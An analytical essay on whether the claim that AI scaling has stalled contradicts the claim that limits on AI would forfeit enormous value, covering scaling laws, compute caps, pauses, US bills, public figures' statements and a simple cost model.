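# Can AI scaling have stalled if limits on AI would still forfeit enormous value?

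## The two claims and the terms they use

Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many proposals to regulate AI target scaling by setting a computation threshold and forbidding, delaying or supervising anything above it. Opponents of these proposals make two arguments in the same debates, and sometimes the same person makes both.

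The *stall claim* is that scaling up AI models now adds little or no capability. The *cost claim* is that legal limits on AI development would forfeit very large economic or strategic value.

The two claims look hard to reconcile. A limit on computation forfeits the value that the extra computation would have produced. Anyone who expects this loss to be large therefore seems to assume that extra computation still produces a lot of value.

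Whether the claim that scaling has stalled conflicts with the claim that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value depends on what their terms mean. The first claim is about scaling, while the second is about AI development, which has other inputs too. The value at stake may be *deployment value*, the economic gain from using existing models more widely and effectively, or *positional value*, which comes from being ahead of a rival, whatever the absolute level reached. Neither obviously requires a model much better than today's. "Limits" can also refer to laws that forbid very different things.

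### Where the computation goes

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token of training text, a rule of thumb still in common use. A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the 10^24 FLOP at which some proposed caps are set.

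Developers use this computation in stages. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes *pretraining* as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model. One form is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *Inference* means running the trained model. Answering each question takes some computation, and "reasoning" models use more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

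Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at inference, although more pretraining compute still helps. So someone who says scaling has stalled may mean only pretraining, while a law that counts training compute may well include the reinforcement learning done in post-training.

Developers also use computation for work that never becomes a product. *Experimental compute* is what they use to test ideas, as distinct from the final training run. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much computation a research project can use relative to its largest training run. The paper introduces a new optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters) and compares it with older ones on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The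 largest model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule of thumb above. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, could supply that in about a month. The whole project used about 22 years of H100 time. A study of optimizers naturally involves many experiments, so the ratio of total compute to the largest run may be quite different at a commercial developer.

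Such work aims at *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computation. Ferbach and colleagues measure it with a compute multiplier. If method A needs C_A operations to reach a given result and method B needs C_B, the multiplier of B over A is C_A/C_B. Their optimizer achieved a multiplier of up to about 1.4 over the usual one, on models far smaller than commercial ones. Developers can sometimes also gain by dividing the same compute budget differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of a growing budget into more parameters, but later research, known as Chinchilla, found that data deserved a larger share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives the multiplier from switching from the Kaplan recipe to the Chinchilla one with the budget held fixed.

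### The scaling law

The link between computation and performance has a formula. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models over a wide range of sizes and recorded each one's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better. The loss followed a power law:

L = a·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, a is a constant, and α is an exponent that sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that α is about 0.05 when a developer divides compute well between model size and data.

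Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent. Suppose the loss starts at 3.0. In the units that Kaplan and colleagues use, this is the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely next tokens. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.67, equivalent to a choice among 14 or 15 tokens. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.38. The second step takes ten times as much additional compute as the first but reduces the loss by less (0.29 against 0.33). Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute.

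This version of the law has no floor, and there must be one, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues note that performance has to flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Later versions therefore add a constant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does in its general definition:

L = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation removes, and the rest is the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent to the total loss, so the 11 percent in the example is a fall in the total. If L∞ were 1.7 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the reducible loss would fall from 1.3 to 0.97, or by 25 percent. An exponent for the reducible loss is therefore larger than 0.05, and the two kinds of exponent should not be compared directly.

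The scaling law predicted diminishing returns from the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, makes this point using the exponents for model size and data, which imply that each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues published those exponents in January 2020, so developers who scaled up afterwards could already tell that each further improvement would take more resources than the last. A smaller gain from the latest tenfold increase than from the one before does not by itself mean that scaling has stalled, because the law predicts it.

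A stall would require something more, such as loss flattening sooner than the curve predicts, or lower loss no longer bringing new abilities. The law doesn't rule out either. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, and its slope can differ between regimes. Loss is also not the same as capability. An 11 percent fall in loss might come with a large change in what a model can do or with hardly any, so researchers also measure capability directly. One such measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

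### Four kinds of limit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how many proposals set a threshold of training compute and regulate whatever exceeds it. The cost depends on what the law does above the threshold, which varies a great deal.

A *compute cap* is a binding upper limit on computation. The simplest form applies to each training run separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a cap of this kind. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upward. People could keep using existing AI models, and runs below 10^22 FLOP, including all the optimizer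 experiments described above, would need no permission.

The draft agreement's ceiling on training compute is below what companies had already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Developers would have to use less compute than before, which is a heavier demand than halting further growth, and a stall at the largest scales would not show that compute is worthless at smaller ones. The draft also restricts research, because algorithmic progress would otherwise make models at the permitted scale steadily more capable. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think it is worth these losses.

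A cap on training runs can extend to models already in use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, but its draft treaty would prohibit developing, deploying, possessing or using systems above that ceiling.

A cap on a developer's total compute works differently from a cap on each training run. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, a company with 10^26 FLOP available in a year could do a hundred runs at the limit, or use it all for experiments and inference. Under a cap on the total, training, experiments and customers' queries all draw on the same allowance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that a threshold can refer to an amount of computation (FLOP) or a processing speed (FLOP per second), and a limit on speed comes close to a limit on the total, since it restricts how much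 computation anyone can do in a year. Two of the eight international proposals they compare include caps on chip production.

The closest American bill to a cap on training runs is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026. According to Heffernan (2026), whose *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* is a polemic against the bill, it would bar the construction or upgrading of AI data centres, including sites of more than 20 megawatts built for dense server racks or liquid cooling, until Congress has passed laws that meet a list of conditions. It would restrict growth in the country's total capacity without setting limits for individual developers. Existing sites could keep running, a company could use as much of their capacity as it liked for one training run, and algorithmic research could continue. Because the bill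 would limit growth in capacity for both training and inference, it would affect deployment value more directly than a cap on training runs does.

Limits on running models are also under discussion. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported in October from a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders, where several speakers favoured a ceiling on how intelligent a system may become but gave few details. The possible forms Newton lists include restrictions on the compute available to a system and on the number of copies of itself it may run.

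A *pause* is a halt to the training of more capable models, for a set time or until some condition is met. The best-known request for a timed pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for six months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an essay on a later debate about pauses, developers could still train smaller models and find new uses for existing ones during such a pause. Chips would keep getting faster and cheaper, and the lack of large models to test ideas on would slow algorithmic progress only slightly. If that is right, a short pause may delay much of the value of scaling without destroying it, except for positional value, which a rival who keeps working could take in the meantime.

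The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) ties its pause to a condition instead of a date. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but without improvements from further training. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, which would add to the losses from delay.

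On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that includes a much narrower delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor. The wait would apply only to that use of the model. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

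The mildest of the four kinds is a reporting or safety duty that begins at a compute threshold. For example, Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, of 29 September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test the most powerful models, defined by their training compute, for dangerous behaviour. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day. Such a duty does not cap scale. Models below the threshold are exempt, and a developer above it may keep scaling if it submits to the tests and meets any attached conditions.

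A single treaty can contain both caps and duties. Miotti and Wasil's would impose safety duties from 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which its prohibition starts. Objections to duties also differ from objections to caps. In October 2026, a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP circulated in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's complaint that the bill would eventually catch start-ups far from the frontier (a *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability reached so far). His objection concerns the burden of compliance, and it would be equally strong whether or not the next tenfold increase in compute brings anything new.

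## Who has made both claims

Speakers contradict themselves only if they claim at about the same time that AI scaling has stalled and that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value, and if the limits they mean would restrict scaling. Someone who said in 2024 that scaling had hit a ceiling and in 2026 that limits would be ruinous may have changed their mind. Someone who expects nothing from bigger models can still object to a law that makes programmers liable for misuse of their code, since the harm from that law doesn't depend on scaling. Most of the prominent opponents of AI regulation avoid contradiction in one of these two ways.

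### Andreessen and Horowitz

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), come closest to making both claims. On a podcast released on 5 November 2024, Andreessen recalled that two years earlier OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been far ahead of every other model. Six models had since reached that level, he said, and they were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Horowitz said the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looked smaller than the steps between OpenAI's earlier models, and he concluded that "we've really slowed down in terms of the amount of improvement". Observer (2024) reported both remarks and noted that the firm was still investing heavily in AI, with $2.25 billion set aside that year for applications and infrastructure.

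The same month, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading developers were getting diminishing returns from scale, and The Information reported that an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion had produced disappointing results in internal tests. TIME counted the two investors among those who echoed these doubts.

Four days before the podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint policy statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The four credited AI with the power to create a whole new economy and asked governments to regulate "only if its benefits outweigh its costs". The podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz described the ceiling was probably *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), which a16z posted on 5 November. That episode also dealt with regulation,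 as well as the geopolitical effects of American technology policy.

So the same two people spoke of a ceiling and of the costs of regulation within a week. But the joint statement makes only a mild version of the cost claim, because its test would permit even a strict rule if the benefits were large enough. The costs it mentions are bureaucratic burdens on start-ups and barriers to forming new businesses, and it does not discuss compute caps.

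Andreessen made a much stronger version of the cost claim about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a few weeks before the podcast. In January 2026, Andreessen said on The a16z Show (*Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*) that a16z had fought the bill hard and that it would have "completely killed AI development in California". He also thought the European Union's AI Act had largely killed AI development in Europe.

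His main objection to SB 1047 was about liability. He said that if someone built an open-source model into a nuclear power plant and the plant melted down five years later, the law would hold the model's original developer responsible. Whether or not he read the bill fairly, this objection doesn't depend on further scaling.

By then Andreessen had also dropped the stall claim. In the same interview he found it hard to imagine that AI had "topped out in any way", and he expected much more sophisticated products within five or ten years. He still thought, as he had in 2024, that competitors catch up quickly once somebody has shown that something is possible. In April 2026, according to the summary of Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026), he said he expects the scaling laws to continue to hold. The summary in Video Highlight's *Marc Andreessen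 introspects on Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* adds that he allows for periods of stagnation between surges, and thinks models would be significantly better if AI chips were cheaper and easier to get.

If more chips would make models significantly better, a cap on computation would forfeit a lot of value, so Andreessen's view of scaling in 2026 supports his opposition to limits. He still opposed them in June 2026, when he argued in *Beyond P(doom)*, a conversation published by a16z (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), that AI's largest effects were still to come and that regulation was among the biggest barriers to them.

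New models gave him reasons to change his mind about scaling, and doing so is no fault in itself. But he opposed regulation just as firmly after he stopped believing in a ceiling, which shows how little that belief mattered to his views on policy. A critic might suspect that an investor in AI companies would have opposed regulation in any case, but that complaint is about his motive and doesn't settle whether he ever held two incompatible beliefs at once.

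### Sacks, Krishnan and Trump

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves all the others behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were beginning to specialise. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* summarised the post the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted it with approval.

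Models can stay close together while all of them improve quickly, so none of this amounts to a stall. Sacks anticipated that misreading and wrote of "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance". He did call AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable and flexible as a human expert) overhyped, and he thought models still couldn't set their own objectives, but he warned that the situation could change. At least one critic has still claimed he thinks models aren't improving, which his post contradicts.

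In the same post, Sacks makes part of a cost claim. He wrote that competition among five American companies "helps America win the AI race", which is an appeal to positional value. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that Sacks warned at Davos in January 2026 that 1,200 different state laws might cause the United States to lose that race. Bove also links Sacks's complaint about a "fit of pessimism" to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. Such a moratorium would restrict computation, as the contradiction requires, but Sacks doesn't claim that scaling has stalled. He thinks that progress is real, gradual and widely shared, and that America should stay ahead. These views are consistent, even if one doubts how much a small lead is worth.

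His later complaint about start-ups and the compute threshold also suggests that scaling has not stalled, since it assumes that small companies will soon find such large training runs worth paying for.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, made a statement that sounds more like a claim that scaling has stalled. After GPT-5 came out, he wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But this is a claim about when AGI will arrive, and someone can deny that AGI is imminent without thinking that scaling has stopped working, because capability could rise steadily with scale for years and still fall short of AGI. Critics also replied that OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be cheap and fast, so it was little evidence of what a much larger model could do.

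A different criticism of Krishnan concerns the step from forecast to policy. GPT-5 was at most evidence against AGI within the next several months or perhaps a year. Officials who make policy as if AGI were decades away are relying on a much stronger forecast, for which they have given no evidence. That is a fair objection to the inference, but not an accusation that anyone holds two conflicting claims.

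President Donald Trump claims that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value, without claiming that scaling has stalled. His executive order of December 2025, which Bove quotes, weakened state-level rules on AI and presented American dominance in AI as depending on companies that are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The argument rests on rivalry between countries and would be somewhat weaker if further development brought nothing new.

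### Both claims in a single text

Two less prominent writers have each made both arguments in the same piece. The first piece appeared in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. It attacks *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The writer of the newsletter From the New World says they wrote the article.

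The article's author writes that progress is "slowing, not accelerating", arguing that research fields tend to follow an S-curve, with fast early gains that taper off. The author supports this with a model from the economist Robin Hanson, which assumes that the computing power needed for different tasks follows a log-normal distribution, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises at a constant rate, and developers move along the bell curve at a steady pace. The number of tasks that become feasible each year rises until they reach the middle of the curve, then falls. The author suspects that AI may already have passed into the harder half of the tasks, but this is a weaker claim than a stall, because the author explicitly denies that progress is over or has "hit a wall".

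The author cites Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, who estimates that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion, and that a single federal reporting rule may take up to 1,140 hours of work per business. The top of that range is more than forty times the bottom, so the estimate supports a claim of very large losses only at its upper end. The figures also cover only paperwork, not the licensing schemes and compute restrictions that the author most wants to prevent. The author argues that the public gets nothing for its money because the dangers are imaginary and the rules expensive, and that argument gets stronger if progress is slowing.

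*Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes both claims. Written before GPT-5 existed, it explains one person's refusal to join PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The post says that the approach based on large language models is "definitely hitting a wall". It also gives opportunity cost as a main reason not to pause, since stopping progress would lose all the good that AI would lead to.

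The author expects the wall to limit only agency, the ability to make plans of several steps and adapt as conditions change. Later GPT models would still get smarter, make fewer things up and take over more jobs. As a test, the author imagines asking a model to make a sphere in Blender, a 3D graphics program, which means finding the right website, installing the software and learning to use it. No model could do this at the time, and the author doubted that any future GPT would. (By April 2026 Andreessen was listing agents among the things that now worked.) The position is coherent, because on these premises scaling brings value without danger, so a pause would forfeit a lot and protect nobody.

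The author calls agency both the most useful and the most dangerous capability an AI could have. If scaling can't supply agency, a pause on scaling alone gives up only the lesser part of AI's value. The loss is large only if the pause covers AI research in general, including research on whatever new design might supply agency, and the author does shift to writing about stopping "AI research". But the danger would come from that same research. The author accepts this and would probably favour stopping if AI came close to dangerous capabilities before safety research was ready. The opportunity-cost argument therefore works best against a pause on all AI research, while the claim that scaling has stalled works best against a pause on scaling alone.

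### People who hold one claim, or hold both in a qualified form

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has moved in the opposite direction from Andreessen. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, LeCun joked that AI wasn't hitting a wall, and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance. Marcus (2025) recalls the remark with some satisfaction in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. LeCun has since become one of the best-known critics of the idea that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence.

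He also opposed SB 1047, arguing that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave research and development alone. He has therefore made a version of each claim, but the stall he describes affects only one kind of system. He expects large gains from other designs, which could also be delayed by rules on research or a cap on a developer's total compute. His claims would be harder to reconcile if he objected to a cap that applied only to language models.

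Marcus says scaling has stalled, and he also supports regulation. In February 2025 he wrote that "pure scaling has not worked", after the industry had invested about half a trillion dollars in it. He conceded that extra computation at inference helps for a while, at least in mathematics and programming, and he wanted investment in AI to continue, though not in "more of the same". He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI needed much stronger oversight, and he worries mostly that systems already in use are unreliable. He cited Andreessen's remark about the ceiling as early evidence that scaling was failing, so people on both sides of the argument over regulation have used that remark.

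Nadella was more careful. In a late 2024 speech, which Marcus also quotes, he said that scaling laws were empirical observations, not physical laws, and that some scepticism about them was good. He had just signed a policy statement committing Microsoft to large investments in AI infrastructure, but investing under uncertainty is normal, and he was open to the possibility of a stall without asserting that one had happened.

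Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes neither claim in full. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That proved too early, but it shows how fast he expected progress to be. In November 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves, according to Bove. His legislative outline includes a short delay but no general pause, so he too thinks some limits would do more harm than good.

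The table sorts these people by what they said, with a date where someone changed position.

| | Warns of large costs from limits or regulation | Supports some limits or regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Says that scaling or progress has stalled or slowed | Andreessen and Horowitz (2024); the author in City Journal; the author of *Why I’m not doing PauseAI*; LeCun (language models only) | Marcus |
| Makes no such claim | Andreessen (2026); Sacks; Trump | Amodei |

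Krishnan is absent because his post about AGI makes neither claim. The upper left cell lists the people who might be contradicting themselves, but none of them clearly says both that more training compute brings almost nothing and that a cap on it would forfeit enormous value. Andreessen, Horowitz and the City Journal author were objecting to compliance burdens and liability, LeCun was defending other kinds of research, and the LessWrong author still expected useful gains from scale.

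### Inconsistent people and inconsistent coalitions

A listener can more easily arrive at both claims by combining what several people have said. A member of Congress might read in City Journal that progress is slowing, take Krishnan's post to mean that scaling is finished, and then hear from Sacks that a moratorium on data centres could lose the race with China. This person may conclude both that more computation is useless and that restricting it would be a disaster, though none of the three said that.

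Members of a coalition can agree on a conclusion, here that Congress should reject a certain bill, without agreeing on the reasons. If their reasons are incompatible, at least one reason is wrong, but nobody has to be irrational or dishonest. Two separate arguments for a conclusion ordinarily make it more secure than one, but when each undermines a premise of the other, the listener can't count both in its favor and has to decide which to believe.

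Some coalitions, such as a company or an administration that issues official positions, owe the public a single account and can contradict themselves much as a person can. Sacks and Krishnan, both in the White House, spoke about AI in the same month of 2025. Their statements are compatible because AGI may be some way off while models improve strongly and rivals compete over each improvement.

Few critics seem to have explicitly said that the two claims contradict each other. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* makes both, but the replies to it address them one at a time. One commenter argues that another approach may soon produce the abilities that language models lack, and that losing "many billions of dollars in profits" doesn't justify risking the end of the world. Another complains that the post gives no evidence that AI is as valuable as it claims.

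An exchange between two other forum commenters comes closer to the charge of inconsistency, although it concerns the scientific value of larger models, not their economic value. One commenter thought it more than 90 percent likely that the language-model approach was plateauing. He opposed a pause on large training runs, partly because researchers would lose the chance to learn about safety from the resulting models, and said he would sooner delay building chip factories. The other replied that if language models really were hitting a wall, it was hard to see why anyone would learn something from much larger ones that they couldn't learn from existing ones. The first answered that experts had learned a lot from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

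Supporters of limits also disagree about scaling. Marcus wants regulation and thinks that scaling has failed. Amodei wants a legally required delay and expects models to become powerful enough to build their own successors. If Marcus is right about scaling, a rule meant to delay much stronger models would have less progress to slow. If Amodei is right, Marcus has underestimated the systems he wants to regulate. A legislator who cites both in support of a compute cap faces the same difficulty as one who cites City Journal and Sacks against it.

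## The argument that the two claims conflict

People who sense a conflict between the stall claim and the cost claim rarely spell out the reasoning. It takes four premises:

1. More training compute now yields little extra capability.
2. A limit restricts only training compute.
3. The cost of a limit is the value of the capability it prevents.
4. If a limit prevents little capability, it forfeits little value.

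Therefore, a limit costs little.

Premise 1 is the stall claim, and the conclusion denies the cost claim. The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. A limit can prevent only the capability that the forbidden compute would have produced (premise 2), which is little (premise 1). So little capability has little value (premise 4), and the limit forfeits only that value (premise 3). Anyone who makes both claims therefore has to reject premise 2, 3 or 4.

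Premise 1 must also hold across the whole range of compute that the limit forbids. Even if scaling has stalled at the largest scales, going back to smaller ones, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require, could still forfeit a lot of value. The argument is therefore strongest when the limit is set at or above the present scale.

### Adding up the cost

The cost of a limit is the sum, over the years it affects, of the value AI would have produced without the limit minus the value it produces with it:

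Cost = Σ [V_without(t) − V_with(t)]

V(t) is the value in year t. Economists usually give later years less weight, but the example below does not. Any value the limit doesn't affect appears in both terms and cancels out. For example, if a law forbids larger training runs but people keep using existing models exactly as before, the value of that use doesn't count as forfeited, however great it is.

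Suppose that the annual value of AI rises by b with each tenfold increase in training compute, and that this compute grows fivefold a year. Over two years, compute grows 25-fold, which is about 1.4 tenfold increases (log10 25 ≈ 1.4). A cap that freezes compute for two years therefore leaves annual value about 1.4b lower than it would be without the cap. The loss is $140 billion a year if b is $100 billion, and $14 billion a year if b is $10 billion.

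The disagreement about whether scaling has stalled is about b, the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute multiplied by the value of each unit of capability. Premise 1 is that the first factor is small, and premise 4 is that the second isn't large enough to make up for it. Someone who assumes that b is $10 billion when discussing scaling and $100 billion when discussing regulation is using two values for the same number.

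Diminishing returns alone don't make b small, because the example already includes them by having each tenfold increase in compute add only the same b. They do make the loss from a partial limit smaller than it sounds. A developer that had to give up half its compute would lose only 0.3b a year, or $30 billion at the higher value of b. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies this reasoning to American companies, which would lose less ground than people expect if they gave up a large share of their compute. So someone can believe firmly in scaling and still think a mild limit would forfeit fairly little value.

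The value forfeited also depends on how fast compute would otherwise grow. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that fivefold annual growth might be feasible, though ambitious. If compute grew by only 63 percent a year, two years of growth would be worth 0.42b, less than a third of the value at fivefold growth. A shortage of chips or electricity would hold developers back even without a law, so the growth it prevented wouldn't count as a loss caused by the law.

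The total also depends on what happens when the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that resumes larger training runs would return to its old rate of improvement or catch up to where it would have been. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the first possibility as a benchmark in which a pause delays each milestone but doesn't change how the developer progresses afterwards. That benchmark fails when compute grows, because a developer that has waited resumes with more compute available.

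Over ten years from the start of the cap, the invented example gives these totals:

| What happens after two years | b = $100 billion | b = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Developers catch up at once | $140 billion | $14 billion |
| Growth resumes at the old rate, two years behind | $1.26 trillion | $126 billion |
| The cap stays in place for all ten years | $3.5 trillion | $350 billion |

Each total is proportional to b, so people who disagree tenfold about b also disagree tenfold about the cost of any given limit. But the totals in the bottom row are 25 times those in the top row. Someone who almost believes scaling has stalled and opposes a permanent cap may therefore expect a larger loss from that cap than an enthusiast for scaling expects from a short pause ($350 billion against $140 billion), and neither has made a mistake. A critic has to check that two people, or one person on two occasions,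 mean the same limit before accusing them of inconsistency.

### An attempt with real quantities

Nobody seems to have measured b. In September, Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much growth and capability the world would lose over one, five or more years if frontier training stopped. In this scenario, people could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. He had seen no great analysis of the question.

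Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (May 2026) attempts to model part of the value that limits on AI would forfeit. It assumes that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress in capability to a fifth of its normal speed. The model projects annual revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry of $911 billion in 2028, compared with $1.52 trillion without the pause. By 2040, projected revenue is $26 trillion with the pause and $201 trillion without it.

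The gap keeps widening because revenue compounds, whereas value in the invented example rises by a fixed amount per step. Another assumption is that regulation after the pause would halve the normal rate of improvement. This seems to matter more than the pause does. The estimated immediate fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one, but ranges from 24.5 to 30.3 percent depending on how strict the later rules are.

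The model's training dependence parameter, which is close to premise 1, sets how much of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training runs. The index falls by 22.2 percent at the low setting of 0.25 and by 31.2 percent at the high setting of 0.8. So investors would lose a lot even if most of the value came from models that already exist. Part of the reason may be that the pause is assumed to cut spending on training by 90 percent, which would hurt chip makers whatever the next models could do.

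That result weakens premise 3 somewhat, but less than the percentages suggest. A fall in share prices measures what shareholders expect to lose, and other people would gain some of that value, since the author expects the price of computation to fall and its use for inference to rise. The author also calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary. The model implies that AI companies would lose about $840 trillion in market value, which is hard to believe, since it is more than eleven times the value the model assumes for the whole S&P 500. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its totals.

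### Contradiction and tension

The stall claim and the cost claim are in tension, but they don't contradict each other. Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true, whatever else is the case, as with "the bill passed" and "the bill did not pass". The stall claim and the cost claim conflict only if premises 2 to 4 hold, so a further premise can remove the tension. For example, a shopkeeper might say that extra advertising no longer brings in more customers, and also that a ban on advertising would ruin her. This sounds inconsistent until she explains that the ban would remove the advertisements she already has.

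The attempts to reconcile the two claims differ in which premise they reject. Premise 2 is false if a limit on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress, or if the law would restrict the deployment of existing models. Premise 3 may fail when countries are rivals, since falling behind can be a loss in itself. Premise 4 fails if small gains in capability are worth a great deal. Premise 1 is weaker when the stall is uncertain, because someone who only suspects a stall must allow for the chance that there isn't one.

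Finding a false premise removes the logical conflict, but it doesn't show that the loss would be very large. Suppose someone accepts that b is $10 billion and still says that the two-year cap would forfeit $140 billion a year. Lost scaling accounts for $14 billion of that, so they have to explain the other $126 billion. If they say that the cap would also slow research, they have to argue that it would slow research enough to forfeit that much.

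The extra premise must also be consistent with the person's other claims. Someone who dismisses compute caps as useless because better algorithms would soon get around them can't easily also claim that the caps would stop algorithmic progress.

An opponent of limits who is convinced that scaling has stalled could instead drop the claim that limits would forfeit enormous value. If bigger models would be no more capable, they would probably be no more dangerous either, so a limit would add too little safety to justify even a small loss. This is a good argument against a limit, and it doesn't depend on the losses being enormous.

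### The same test for supporters of limits

Some supporters of limits say both that the next generations of models would transform the world and that doing without them for a while would cost little. The first claim implies that b is very large. If b were $5 trillion, a two-year cap would leave annual value $7 trillion lower than it would be without one. These supporters therefore have to reject a premise, for the same reason that a careless opponent of limits does.

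A common answer is that people would keep the models they already have. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everybody could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which "could still transform science, medicine, and the economy". An October op-ed in Mint, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models and allowing chips that can only run approved ones. It says that countries could then keep the economic benefits of inference, and that such a pause could last a decade or more.

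These are good replies to anyone who thinks a pause means switching AI off, but they don't answer the charge of inconsistency, because the value of existing models appears on both sides of the cost formula and cancels out. The cost is the value the missing models would have added. One could argue that businesses will need years to absorb today's models, so new ones would add little in the meantime, but that amounts to saying b is small for now.

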